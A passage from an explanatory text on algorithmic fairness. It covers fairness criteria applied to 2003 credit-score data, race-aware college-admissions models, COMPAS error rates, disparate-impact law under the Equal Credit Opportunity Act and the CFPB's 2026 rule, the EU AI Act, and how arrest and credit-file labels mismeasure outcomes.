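Hardt and colleagues reject demographic parity for two reasons. A lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. The rule also forbids perfect prediction when base rates differ. A lender who knew exactly who would repay would approve 72 people from group A and 40 from group B, which violates demographic parity but satisfies the other two rules. Demographic parity does have the advantage of not requiring data on who repaid. Equal opportunity depends on accurate repayment records, and Hardt and colleagues warn that recorded outcomes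 can be unreliable or biased.

### The 2003 credit scores

To test these rules on real borrowers, researchers need each person's score, repayment record and race. American lenders mostly don't have all three, because federal rules generally bar them from asking about an applicant's race outside mortgages, as Kumar, Hines and Dickerson explain in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022).

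In a 2003 law, Congress ordered a study of how credit scoring affects minorities and other groups. The Federal Reserve published it in 2007 as the *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring*. Its staff obtained credit records as of June 30, 2003 for 301,536 people from TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus. They combined these with Social Security Administration data on race, and looked at the same people's credit records again at the end of 2004.

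The case study by Hardt and colleagues used TransRisk, TransUnion's own score, although they call the scores FICO scores. The data contained 301,536 credit records, which they describe as 301,536 scores, but about 20% of the people had no commercial score.

Hardt and colleagues counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. They assumed that an imaginary lender breaks even at a score of 620, which was then a common cutoff for prime loans and which Fannie Mae kept until 2025. At that score 82% of people did not default, so approving someone who defaults costs this lender 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing someone who would have paid. The researchers then worked out the most profitable cutoffs under each rule for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people.

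| Rule | How the lender sets its cutoffs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---:|
| Maximum profit | For each group, the score at which 82% of that group do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One score for everyone, at which 82% of all people do not default | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One per group, so that the same share of non-defaulters qualifies | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two per group with a lottery in between, so that non-defaulters qualify at equal rates and so do defaulters | 80.2% |
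| Demographic parity | One per group, so that the same share of each group qualifies | 69.8% |

With the race-blind cutoff, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Demographic parity reversed the gap. The equal opportunity cutoffs produced a result between these two and cost the lender 7.2% of its maximum profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity cost. All the rules with separate cutoffs would conflict with American lending law, which forbids treating applicants differently because of race.

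The race-blind rule loses a little profit because the scores were not perfectly calibrated by race. The Federal Reserve reported that, on average, Black borrowers fell seriously behind on payments more often than other borrowers with similar scores, while Asian borrowers did so less often than their scores predicted. A lender interested only in profit would therefore require a higher score from Black applicants.

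Equalized odds costs the lender money because the scores predicted default more accurately for white people than for the other groups, and the rule doesn't let the lender use that extra accuracy. Hardt and colleagues found that the rule made it slightly harder for non-defaulters in every group to get loans. This is a serious objection, since it leaves some of the people the rule is meant to protect worse off.

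Hardt and colleagues argue that the lender's loss under equal opportunity is a useful incentive. If a lender only maximizes profit, a small group whose members are hard to assess may get few loans, and the lender has little reason to improve its predictions. Under equal opportunity, poor predictions reduce the lender's profit, and it can recover some of that profit by gathering better information. This argument assumes that the lender won't cut back on lending, since it could also satisfy the rule by raising the cutoff for everyone else. A lower cutoff also harms some borrowers, because it gives loans to more people who will default.

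The profit figures are for an imaginary lender that differs from real lenders in important ways. An 18% chance of falling behind on any account corresponds to only about a 2% chance on an individual new loan. TransUnion designed TransRisk to assess existing accounts, not new applications. People without a score were more likely to be Black, young or living in a low-income area, so the data leave out many of the people who have the most trouble getting credit.

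Some of the data on race were also estimated. Before 1981 the form for a Social Security card offered only "white", "Black" and "other", so the Federal Reserve's staff used a statistical model to estimate who would have chosen one of the categories added later. The data are therefore less reliable for Asian and Hispanic people than for Black and white people.

The data are now more than twenty years old and predate the 2008 financial crisis. The Federal Reserve warned that its results might not hold in other periods, because credit use and economic conditions change. The 92.8% figure is therefore no guide to what equal opportunity would cost a lender today. A lender can never earn more under equalized odds than under equal opportunity, whatever the data, because equalized odds adds a condition. But the gap between them, and the position of the other rules, could easily change. Researchers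 still use the data because there is so little to replace them. Kumar and colleagues quote an assessment that calls the 2007 study one of the few robust public studies of credit scores and discrimination in the United States.

### Two lenders with identical records

Hardt and colleagues also identified a limit that better data would not remove. They constructed two situations that seem very different in fairness but produce exactly the same scores, groups and outcomes.

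In one, 88% of the first group repay and 12% of the second. The lender knows each applicant's financial record, along with something that gives away the group, such as the language the family speaks at home. The financial record differs between the groups only because repayment does. The most accurate score is

score = financial record + group marker,

where the marker is +1 for the first group and −1 for the second. Two people with the same financial record get scores two points apart because of the language they speak at home.

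In the other situation, repayment depends only on wealth, and one group is wealthier. The most accurate score is a person's wealth, and the lender never considers which group the person belongs to.

Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that the two lenders' data on score, group and outcome match. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of repaying in both cases. With the first lender, it could belong to someone in the favored group with a financial record of −1, or to someone in the other group with a record of +1. With the second lender, people who score 0 have the same wealth whichever group they are in. Both scores are calibrated and both violate equalized odds, so an auditor who has only these data has to reach the same verdict on both.

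To satisfy equalized odds, both lenders make the same correction, subtracting the group marker from the score. This stops the first lender from profiling people by language, but it makes the second start treating people differently by group, so that a member of the wealthier group needs more wealth to get the same score.

An auditor therefore has to find out what the inputs are and why they predict repayment, which even data on every applicant can't show without an understanding of the causes. The second lender isn't necessarily innocent either, since past discrimination may explain the gap in wealth. Hardt and colleagues recommend using their measure to find problems that need investigation, and say that neither passing nor failing it proves anything about fairness. Even this is difficult for car loans and credit cards, because the lender usually has no record of race. Kumar and colleagues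 report that the federal consumer finance regulator has sometimes estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses.

### Predicting college grades with and without race

Equal opportunity changes the cutoffs applied to a finished score. It leaves open whether the score itself should take race into account. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that the score should. They say concern for fairness may justify different cutoffs for different groups but should never change how the predictions are made.

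Suppose a college wants students who will get good grades, and also wants to admit a certain number of Black students. Whatever that number is, the college will want the Black applicants likely to do best, so it needs the most accurate ranking within each group. If using race makes the ranking more accurate, leaving race out means lower grades, fewer Black students or both.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), a longer paper by an overlapping team, describes a test on American students who entered eighth grade in 1988. It covered 4,274 white and 469 Black students who later attended a four-year college. The models used high school information, including grades and test results, to predict whether a student's college grade point average would fall below 2.75 on a four-point scale. A hypothetical college then ranked Black and white students on separate lists and chose how far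 down each list to admit.

The researchers compared three models while holding the share of admitted students with averages below 2.75 at 14%. With a model that did not use race, Black students made up 7% of the admitted class. With a model that first adjusted the data so that Black and white students had the same average test scores, grades and other measures, Black students made up 11%. With a model that used each student's race, they made up 19%.

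The gain came from better choices among Black applicants. High school results predicted college grades differently for Black and white students, but a race-blind model has to use them the same way for everyone. It ranked some Black students among the riskiest applicants, while the race-aware model correctly ranked them among the safest. With the race-blind model, the college turned away Black students who would have done well and admitted others who did worse.

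The result assumes that the college is allowed to use separate lists, that grades measure what the college cares about, and that students would earn the same grades there as at the college they attended. The sample of Black students was small, and the data had no SAT or ACT scores, which admissions offices often use.

Giving a model information about race does not always help the disadvantaged group. In the 2003 credit data, Black borrowers repaid less often than others with similar scores, so a model that used race would probably have given them lower scores. Separate cutoffs for each racial group could make up for this, but where the law forbids them, using the more accurate model could leave Black applicants worse off.

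*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* describes an imaginary city where Black and white residents commit crimes equally often, but half the arrests of Black residents are false. A race-blind model that used arrest records would overstate Black defendants' risk of missing a court date, because it would treat every past arrest as equally informative. A race-aware model could learn to give their arrests less weight.

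American colleges can no longer follow the advice on admissions. The Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) that colleges violate the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause when they favor applicants because of race, as Puelz notes in *Racial Preferences at a Texas Medical School* (2026). The ruling bars separate lists, and a college would find it very hard to defend a model that used an applicant's race to predict grades.

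Researchers have since studied models that don't use race. ACT's *Predicting College Freshman GPA* (2025) favors combining high school grades with ACT scores, though ACT sells the test. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) reports that removing race from a ranking algorithm made outcomes more arbitrary for most applicants. Outcomes were already fairly arbitrary. When the researchers retrained the same model on resampled versions of the data, at most 9% of applicants were consistently in the top 20%.

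### Equal opportunity for defendants

Hardt and colleagues describe equal opportunity in terms of an "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan. Applicants who would repay want the lender to select them, but defendants do not want a court to select them for detention. There are two ways to apply the rule to defendants.

One way to apply equal opportunity to recidivism prediction is to treat a low risk score as the equivalent of a loan. Defendants who would not reoffend should then get low scores at the same rate in each group. COMPAS failed this test in Broward County. ProPublica reported the same disparity as a difference in false positive rates, the share of defendants who did not reoffend but got high scores.

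Equal opportunity can also be applied to COMPAS by following the statistical convention and calling a new arrest the positive outcome. COMPAS would then have to flag the same share of the people in each racial group who go on to be rearrested. It failed this test too, because it missed a larger share of rearrested white defendants than of rearrested Black defendants. Closing this gap might protect potential victims more evenly, but it would not ensure equal treatment of defendants who are not rearrested. This version of equal opportunity is better suited to dropout warnings that bring real help, because the pupils who would otherwise drop out are the ones who need the flag. Anyone who applies fairness software to court data has to check which outcome the program treats as the advantage.

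The version of equal opportunity based on low scores makes sense as a measure of which defendants bear an undeserved burden, but it is harder to defend as a rule for courts than for lenders. A lender that approves too few people in one group can close the gap by refusing more people in another, and those it refuses may be able to borrow elsewhere. A court that did the same would jail people who would not have reoffended, just to make the rates match.

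Equal opportunity also ignores everyone who would be rearrested. A lender has some excuse for ignoring people who would default, since the loan might well harm them too. But a defendant awaiting trial has not been convicted, and the new arrest might be for something minor. A court could satisfy equal opportunity even if it detained nearly all the Black defendants who would be rearrested and only half of the white ones. Equalized odds would rule out this difference, but to satisfy it a court might have to decide by lottery whom to jail.

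## Unequal treatment and unequal results in lending

American lending law prohibits separate cutoffs by race. It also distinguishes between how a lender treats applicants and what results its rules produce. For nearly fifty years, federal regulators held that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main law against discrimination in lending, covered both. In April 2026, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) decided that the act covers only how lenders treat applicants.

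### Treatment and impact

**Disparate treatment** means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. A loan officer who asks only Black applicants for a reference does this, and so does a programmer whose formula subtracts points from women's scores. It can also be disguised, as when a bank uses zip codes to keep out Black applicants.

**Disparate impact** means that a neutral rule burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification. Suppose a second bank uses the same zip codes only because they predict default. It makes the same decisions as the first bank, so it refuses far more Black applicants than white ones, but without intending to exclude anyone. A rejected applicant would have to bring a disparate impact claim.

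The Supreme Court established this kind of claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about an employer that required a high school diploma and aptitude tests for certain jobs. Federal regulators later adapted it to lending. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) summarizes the test that applied until July 2026. In the usual order of proof, a claim has three steps:

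1. The applicant or regulator identifies a neutral practice and shows that it has a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group.
2. The lender shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need, such as predicting default.
3. The challenger can still win by showing that the lender could reasonably meet the same need as well in a way that has a less unequal effect.

A gap in approval rates can therefore prompt a claim of discrimination but doesn't settle it. The old official commentary gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft. The minimum might exclude more women than men, but a lender could probably keep it by showing that income was related to creditworthiness for that amount of credit.

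When a lender uses a statistical model, the third step becomes a search for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the lender about as well and produces less unequal results. Suppose a student loan company has 500 white and 500 Black applicants and can choose between two models. One uses the default rate at the applicant's college, and the other uses the applicant's own record of paying bills.

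| | College model | Payment model |
|---|---:|---:|
| White applicants approved | 400 (80%) | 350 (70%) |
| Black applicants approved | 200 (40%) | 250 (50%) |
| Total loans | 600 | 600 |
| Defaults | 30 | 30 |

The payment model halves the gap in approval rates, from 40 to 20 percentage points, and costs the lender nothing. Once someone had pointed this out, the lender would struggle to justify the college model. If the payment model led to 36 defaults instead of 30, the two sides would have to argue about whether it met the lender's need "as well". Developers can often build several models with similar accuracy from the same data, and the choice between them can affect the gap in approval rates.

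### Why separate cutoffs count as unequal treatment

The lender in the equal-opportunity example required a score of 4 from group A and 3 from group B. Applicants with a score of 3 had a 60% chance of repaying in either group, but the lender would approve only those in group B. If the groups are racial, the lender would be treating these applicants differently solely because of their race.

Under the official commentary to Regulation B, the rules that implement ECOA, a lender may use age in a statistical scoring system if it doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them. The lender may not use any other protected trait. A lender therefore can't correct a disparate impact by adjusting scores by race. Nor can it set different cutoffs by race, because lowering a group's cutoff by one point has the same effect as adding a point to every score in that group. The rule would also bar a lender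 from using the kind of race-aware predictions that Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues recommended for college admissions.

ECOA has long had an exception for special-purpose credit programs, which serve people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. A bank could, for example, offer a mortgage program to Black first-time buyers if it had a written plan and evidence of need. The 2026 rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. They may still use other protected traits, such as religion or age, but only with evidence that those traits would have kept each borrower from getting the credit without the program. In June 2026 the agency also withdrew its earlier guidance on these programs, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026).

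Choosing the payment model over the college model is different from using separate cutoffs, because everyone faces the same formula and an applicant's race never changes the result. But the lender has to look at results by race to make the choice. The CFPB objects that fear of disparate-impact claims pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race, which it considers close to what the Constitution forbids governments to do. Defenders of such claims reply that looking for a fairer rule for everyone is not the same as favoring particular applicants. This reply is convincing when the new model is just as accurate, but weaker when a lender accepts a less accurate model only to improve its racial figures.

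### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that he had received 20 times his wife's credit limit on the new Apple Card, although the couple filed joint tax returns. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, reported that his limit was ten times his wife's. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, replied that it did not know applicants' sex or marital status when it made credit decisions.

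That reply addressed open disparate treatment but not disparate impact. A formula that never uses sex can still favor men, for example by rewarding a long credit history in a population where men have longer ones. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated both possibilities and published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021. The department examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination of either kind. Men and women with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results. The department criticized the bank's customer service and lack of transparency, however.

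Many of the couples had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to similar limits. But lenders assess each spouse separately, and two people who share a bank account can have different incomes, debts and records of missed payments. A comparison of a few couples is therefore weak evidence of whether the bank discriminated. Comparing hundreds of thousands of applicants provides much better evidence, but a narrower concern remains. A wife who has spent years using cards in her husband's name may have a weaker credit file than he does, and a comparison of people with similar files treats that difference as legitimate.

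### Mortgage prices online and in person

Lenders can also treat borrowers unequally in the prices they charge. This is hard to test for because a lender can usually say that a higher interest rate reflects a higher risk of default. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) found a group of loans for which this explanation mostly fails.

Fannie Mae and a similar company, Freddie Mac, buy mortgages from lenders and bear the loss if borrowers default. In return, they charge lenders a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. The researchers compared borrowers in the same cell of the grid that sets this fee. Since the lender had passed on the risk of default, that risk could not explain why one borrower in a cell paid more than another.

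In a 2019 working paper based on loans from 2009 to 2015, the team reported that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more in interest on loans to buy a home and 0.036 points more when they refinanced. On a $300,000 loan, that is about $237 and $108 in the first year. In the published version, the team estimated the total cost to these borrowers at more than $450 million a year.

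The working paper drew attention for finding that online lenders' price gaps were about 40% smaller than those of face-to-face lenders. But in the published version, the gaps were similar at both kinds of lender for loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. For loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which supports borrowers with small down payments, online lenders had smaller gaps in 2009–2015, but in 2018–2019 only on refinancing. Lending without a loan officer therefore did not reliably remove the disparity.

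Software can produce such a gap without using race. If a lender charges more to people who are unlikely to compare offers, and Black and Hispanic borrowers tend to compare fewer offers, they will pay more on average. The lender profits from this, so competition for good borrowers won't necessarily stop it.

Other researchers dispute how much of the gap in interest rates reflects a gap in overall price. Borrowers can pay an upfront charge, known as discount points, to get a lower rate. Bhutta and Hizmo (2021), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, studied federally insured loans and found that differences in points offset the differences in rates. Black, Hispanic and white borrowers were offered the same combinations of rates and points but chose different ones. This is a serious objection to estimates based on interest rates alone, because two borrowers with different rates may have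 paid the same overall price.

### Who gains from better predictions

In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied who gains when lenders adopt more accurate models. They used data on American mortgages made between 2009 and 2013 to predict which borrowers would fall seriously behind within three years. They compared a traditional statistical model with a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. The random forest was more accurate, but it lowered predicted risk for a smaller share of Black and Hispanic borrowers than of white and Asian borrowers.

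A flexible model might have this effect because it infers people's race from other facts and uses it to predict default, or because it captures the relationship between finances and default more precisely. The researchers attributed most of the effect to the greater precision.

Precision alone can benefit one group more than another, as an invented example shows. Suppose equal numbers of borrowers have low, medium and high debts. A simple model has to fit a straight line to their default risk, while a flexible model can follow the actual pattern.

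| Debt | Actual risk | Straight-line estimate | Effect of switching to the flexible model |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Low | 2% | 1% | Estimated risk rises |
| Medium | 4% | 6% | Estimated risk falls |
| High | 12% | 11% | Estimated risk rises |

If most borrowers in one racial group have medium debts and most in another have high debts, the first group gains and the second loses. Neither model uses race, even indirectly, and the new estimates are correct for everyone.

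Fuster and colleagues then put their predictions into a simple model of a competitive mortgage market. In the model, machine learning increased the differences in interest rates between and within racial groups. The prices are simulated, so they can't show what real lenders charged after adopting machine learning.

A lender with such a model would have a good defense against a disparate-impact claim, because predicting default accurately is a legitimate business need. The challenger would have to find another model that predicted about as well and produced less unequal results. The study therefore gives lenders a reason to look for alternatives before they replace an old model, but it does not show that machine learning is unlawful.

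### The settlement with Earnest

The student lender Earnest used a variable much like the one in the college model above. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the company over its lending models. According to the attorney general, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants in approvals and loan terms.

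A college's default rate describes other people who went there, so two graduates with the same job, income and payment record could get different offers because their classmates defaulted at different rates. The average may still help to predict default, so Earnest could have tried to justify using it as a business need. But the attorney general also alleged that the company had not tested its models for disparate impact, and a lender that never tests is unlikely to find a better alternative.

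Another complaint concerned a rule that automatically refused applicants without at least a green card, a permanent residence permit. Earnest agreed to set up formal oversight of its models and test them for unfair results. Because the company settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true or whether the college variable was justified.

### The 2026 rule

The CFPB published its new rule on April 22, 2026, at 91 Fed. Reg. 21,620, and it took effect on July 21. Regulation B now states that ECOA does not provide for the "effects test", the older name for disparate impact. A neutral practice breaks the law only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to help or harm people because of a protected trait.

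Under the rule, the first zip-code bank is still liable because it chose zip codes to keep out Black applicants, but the second is not, even though its lending records are identical. A statistical analysis of decisions can't distinguish the banks, so a rejected applicant would need evidence of motive, such as emails about why the bank used zip codes.

The agency had already stopped using disparate impact in its own supervision and enforcement, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). An executive order in April 2025 had directed federal agencies to abandon such claims as far as possible. The Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces lending law, made the same change in August 2026, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

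### The argument over the statute

The CFPB says it is only reading the law as Congress wrote it. ECOA makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and other traits, and does not mention the effects of a lender's actions. The agency compares ECOA with other laws that the Supreme Court has interpreted.

| Law | Relevant wording | Supreme Court on disparate impact |
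|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, on jobs | "otherwise adversely affect" a person's status as an employee | Allowed in 1971 |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Similar wording, for age | Allowed in 2005 |
| Fair Housing Act, on sales and rentals | "otherwise make unavailable" a home | Allowed in 2015 |
| Fair Housing Act, on home loans and related transactions | "discriminate against any person" because of race and other traits | Allowed in 2015 |
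| ECOA | "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and other traits | Not decided |

The Fair Housing Act's section on home loans is the main difficulty for the agency, because its wording resembles ECOA's and also lacks a phrase about effects. The agency answers that the same section protects property appraisers who consider factors other than race. It argues that appraisers would need this protection only if someone could sue them over the effects of neutral factors, so Congress must have had disparate impact in mind. ECOA's exceptions instead permit lenders to ask about or use protected traits, which would otherwise be disparate treatment.

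Opponents have better evidence about what Congress intended. When Congress extended ECOA to race in 1976, a Senate report said courts and agencies could "look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and named *Griggs* as a guide. The agency accepts that a House report also supports disparate-impact claims, but argues that committee reports are not law and can't add words to the statute.

Opponents also point out that ECOA tells courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which implies that some violations are unintentional. The agency replies that the phrase may refer to degrees of intent, from recklessness to deliberate harm. That reading is possible but not the most natural one.

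Lower courts offer opponents some support. Two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA, although the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more have assumed, without deciding, that such claims exist. None of the four analyzed the law's text closely. The outcome probably depends on how much weight judges give to the law's wording compared with its history. The current Supreme Court puts wording first, and its conservative majority may well side with the agency, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor.

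### Should lenders be liable for unequal results?

Whether Congress created this liability is a separate question from whether it is a good idea. About 64,500 people and organizations commented on the proposed rule, and most opposed it. Many argued that intent is especially hard to prove when software makes the decision. A model can produce a racial gap even if nobody at the lender wants one. Without disparate-impact claims, the lender has no duty under ECOA to look for the gap, and less reason to replace the model that causes it.

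Supporters of the rule answered that lenders already want to lend to everyone who will repay, so they have a strong incentive to remove pointless barriers. This is partly true of approvals, since a lender loses profit when it refuses someone who would have repaid. But the lender may not know that a better model exists, and finding one costs money. The argument is weaker for prices, because a lender can gain by overcharging people who don't shop around.

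Supporters also worry that lenders who can't tell in advance whether a neutral policy will have unequal results may drop useful products or stick to cautious rules. Credit unions complained that examiners had measured disparate impact inconsistently. The CFPB adds that the liability may burden AI developers whose models could expand access to credit. These concerns are reasonable, but clearer standards for testing would address some of them without ending liability.

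There is also the practical objection that regulators often have to estimate applicants' race. In comments to the agency, AFSA (2018), a trade association for consumer lenders, called the resulting statistical analyses flawed. Errors in estimating race can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is. That is a good reason not to treat a small estimated gap as proof, but it doesn't justify ignoring a large one.

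Opponents also noted that the agency gave no examples of lenders using race to avoid disparate-impact claims, although this was one of its main fears. An anonymous supporter of the rule replied that no clear evidence shows these claims improve access to credit. Neither side has good evidence about how the threat of liability changes lending. The case for liability is strongest when an equally accurate model with less unequal results is available and the lender has not looked for it, and weakest when the only way to narrow the gap is to make less accurate predictions.

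### The lawsuits and the laws that remain

Two groups of plaintiffs are trying to overturn the rule. On May 27, 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance, the nonprofit Rise Economy and two fair-lending consultancies sued in Washington, D.C. They argue that the agency exceeded its powers and misread ECOA, and that the rule is invalid because of how the agency's acting director got the job, according to the law firm Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). The consultancies also have a commercial interest, since lenders need less fair-lending advice if liability ends.

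The rule remains in force because the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend it while the case continues. The two sides are scheduled to file arguments until January 12, 2027, and Consumer Finance Monitor expects the loser to appeal.

On October 29, 2026, the civil rights organization National Urban League and an association of community developers filed another lawsuit in Massachusetts. They are challenging the end of disparate-impact liability, the limits on special-purpose programs and the narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). This is a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs together with the Legal Defense Fund.

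Even if the rule survives, some lenders can still face legal claims over unequal results. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, so a borrower could still bring a disparate-impact claim over the kind of pricing that Bartlett and colleagues studied. For credit cards, car loans and student loans, borrowers will have to rely mainly on state law. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* warns lenders that they may still be liable under both the Fair Housing Act and state laws. Private plaintiffs can also ask a court to reject the agency's reading of ECOA, since judges have the final say on what a statute means.

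### Courts, schools and the European approach

Americans have even less protection from unequal results in courts and schools. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a person who challenges a neutral government practice under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection has to prove a discriminatory purpose. A defendant could not win such a case just by citing the gap in COMPAS false positive rates. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers schools and other bodies that receive federal money, but in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Court read it as banning only intentional discrimination. Wisconsin's dropout system raised the issue of discrimination more directly, because it used pupils' race as an input.

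The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead places duties on the developers and users of "high-risk" systems without requiring anyone to prove harm first. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, decide on admission to schools or evaluate what pupils have learned. They also include law enforcement tools that assess the risk of reoffending, and systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law. It is less clear whether a dropout warning that only prompts a counselor to call a pupil counts as high-risk.

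Developers of these systems have to manage risks, document how the systems work, allow for human oversight and examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Banks that use AI to assess individuals' creditworthiness, and public bodies that use most kinds of high-risk system, also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights. Under these rules, Earnest would have had to look for bias before a regulator complained. But the Act sets no maximum gap in approval or error rates and doesn't specify which fairness measure to use, such as calibration or equal opportunity. A developer could follow the required procedures and still produce very unequal results, which people would have to challenge under Europe's separate laws against discrimination.

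Since February 2, 2025, the Act has also banned the use of AI in the EU to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to criminal activity.

The duties on high-risk systems in all three fields were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

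## What arrests, credit files and school grades measure

Calibration, predictive parity, equal opportunity and the two error rates all compare a score with a recorded outcome, called the **label**. A model learns to predict the label, which may be a poor measure of what people care about. Courts want to prevent crime, for example, but their records mostly show arrests.

An accurately recorded label can still measure the wrong thing. A court may record the same failure to appear for a defendant who fled the state and one who missed the hearing because a bus didn't come. A label can also be less reliable for one group than for another, for example when police catch a larger share of the offenders in one neighborhood. Separately from any problem with the labels, a model can base its prediction about a person on what others from the same group or school did, whatever that person has done since.

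### Passing every test with the wrong label

Suppose a court releases 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 400 people in each group commit a new crime. Police patrol group A's neighborhoods more heavily, so they arrest 60% of the reoffenders in group A and 30% of those in group B. They never arrest an innocent person. Suppose the court also has a score that predicts these arrests perfectly.

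| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Commit a new crime | 400 | 400 |
| Arrested for it | 240 | 120 |
| Flagged by the score | 240 | 120 |
| Share of reoffenders flagged | 60% | 30% |

Measured against arrests, the score makes no errors. It is calibrated, everyone it flags has a new arrest, and its false positive and false negative rates are zero in both groups. It also satisfies all three conditions in the theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, which can hold together when prediction is perfect. But the score flags reoffenders in group A at twice the rate of those in group B. A test for demographic parity, which ignores the label, would show a difference between the groups, but it would show the same difference if group A really committed twice as many crimes.

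Arrest records alone cannot settle which explanation is right. If police arrest no innocent people,

P(arrest) = P(crime) × P(arrest | crime).

Group A's arrest rate of 24% could mean that 40% of its members reoffended and police arrested 60% of them, or that 24% reoffended and police arrested them all. An auditor needs other evidence about crime or policing to tell which happened.

### Arrests as a measure of crime

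For drug offenses, researchers can compare arrests with what people report in surveys. The American Civil Liberties Union reported in *A Tale of Two Countries* (2020) that police arrested Black Americans for marijuana possession at 3.6 times the rate of white Americans in 2018, although surveys found similar rates of use. The two groups may differ in how honestly they answer surveys or how often they smoke on the street, where they are easier to catch, but these differences would have to be very large to explain such a gap without unequal policing.

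*A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops across the United States* (Pierson, Simoiu and colleagues, 2020) compared traffic stops made at the same time of evening in different seasons, when it was sometimes light and sometimes dark. Officers have more trouble seeing a driver's race in the dark, and Black drivers made up a smaller share of stops after dark, which suggests that race affected whom officers chose to stop. A stop can lead to a search and then an arrest, so the same bias can end up in the records that risk scores use.

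Violent crime may be different because police usually hear about it from a victim or witness, and victims can often describe the offender. Allen Beck of the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics compared arrests with victims' descriptions in *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (2021). Black people made up 13% of the population and 36% of those arrested for serious nonfatal violent crimes. Their share of the offenders victims described did not differ significantly from their share of arrests. For these crimes, unequal policing doesn't seem to explain most of the national gap in arrests.

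Even so, arrests for violence are not a reliable record of who was violent. Victims reported only about 41% of violent crimes to the police in 2019, according to the bureau's national survey, and police solved fewer than half of the violent crimes they knew about, according to the FBI. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) used police reports of violent crimes in 16 states from 2007 to 2016 to look for racial differences in who gets caught. The size and even the direction of the difference depended on the kind of crime and its circumstances, and arrest rates varied widely from place to place. A correction that worked in one county could therefore make matters worse in another.

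A court that wants a better label could count only new arrests for violent offenses. This would exclude many of the minor offenses for which police have the most discretion and come closer to what judges mean by danger. But these arrests are rarer, so a model would have fewer cases to learn from and its estimates would be less certain.

Measurement error also affects the COMPAS error rates. A flagged defendant who committed a crime without being caught counts as a false positive, although the flag was correct. A defendant whom police wrongly arrested counts as a correct flag if COMPAS had flagged them and as a missed reoffender if it had not. The true gap in false positive rates could be larger or smaller than the one ProPublica found, depending on how these mistakes are divided between the groups. The problem is harder still where police use arrest data to decide where to patrol next.

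### Thin credit files

Lenders have a better label than courts, because their own books record missed payments. The weaker part of their data is often the credit file they use to predict missed payments. The Federal Trade Commission reported in 2013 that about 5% of consumers had errors in their files serious enough that they might pay more for a loan. Many other files are accurate but thin, meaning they hold only one or two accounts or a short history.

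Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked credit records for about 50 million American consumers to data on income, race and mortgages to study the effect of thin files. They found that widely used credit scores were 5% to 10% less accurate for minority and low-income borrowers than for others. The scores were noisier for these borrowers, meaning they were worse at separating people who would repay from people who would not.

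Noise in credit files can keep people from getting loans even when a score is calibrated. Suppose 200 people with thick credit files and 200 with thin ones apply for a loan, and 160 in each group would repay. The lender divides each group into the 100 applicants who look safer and the 100 who look riskier.

| | Thick files | Thin files |
|---|---:|---:|
| Repay among the 100 who look safer | 98 | 85 |
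| Repay among the 100 who look riskier | 62 | 75 |
| Repay among all 200 | 160 | 160 |

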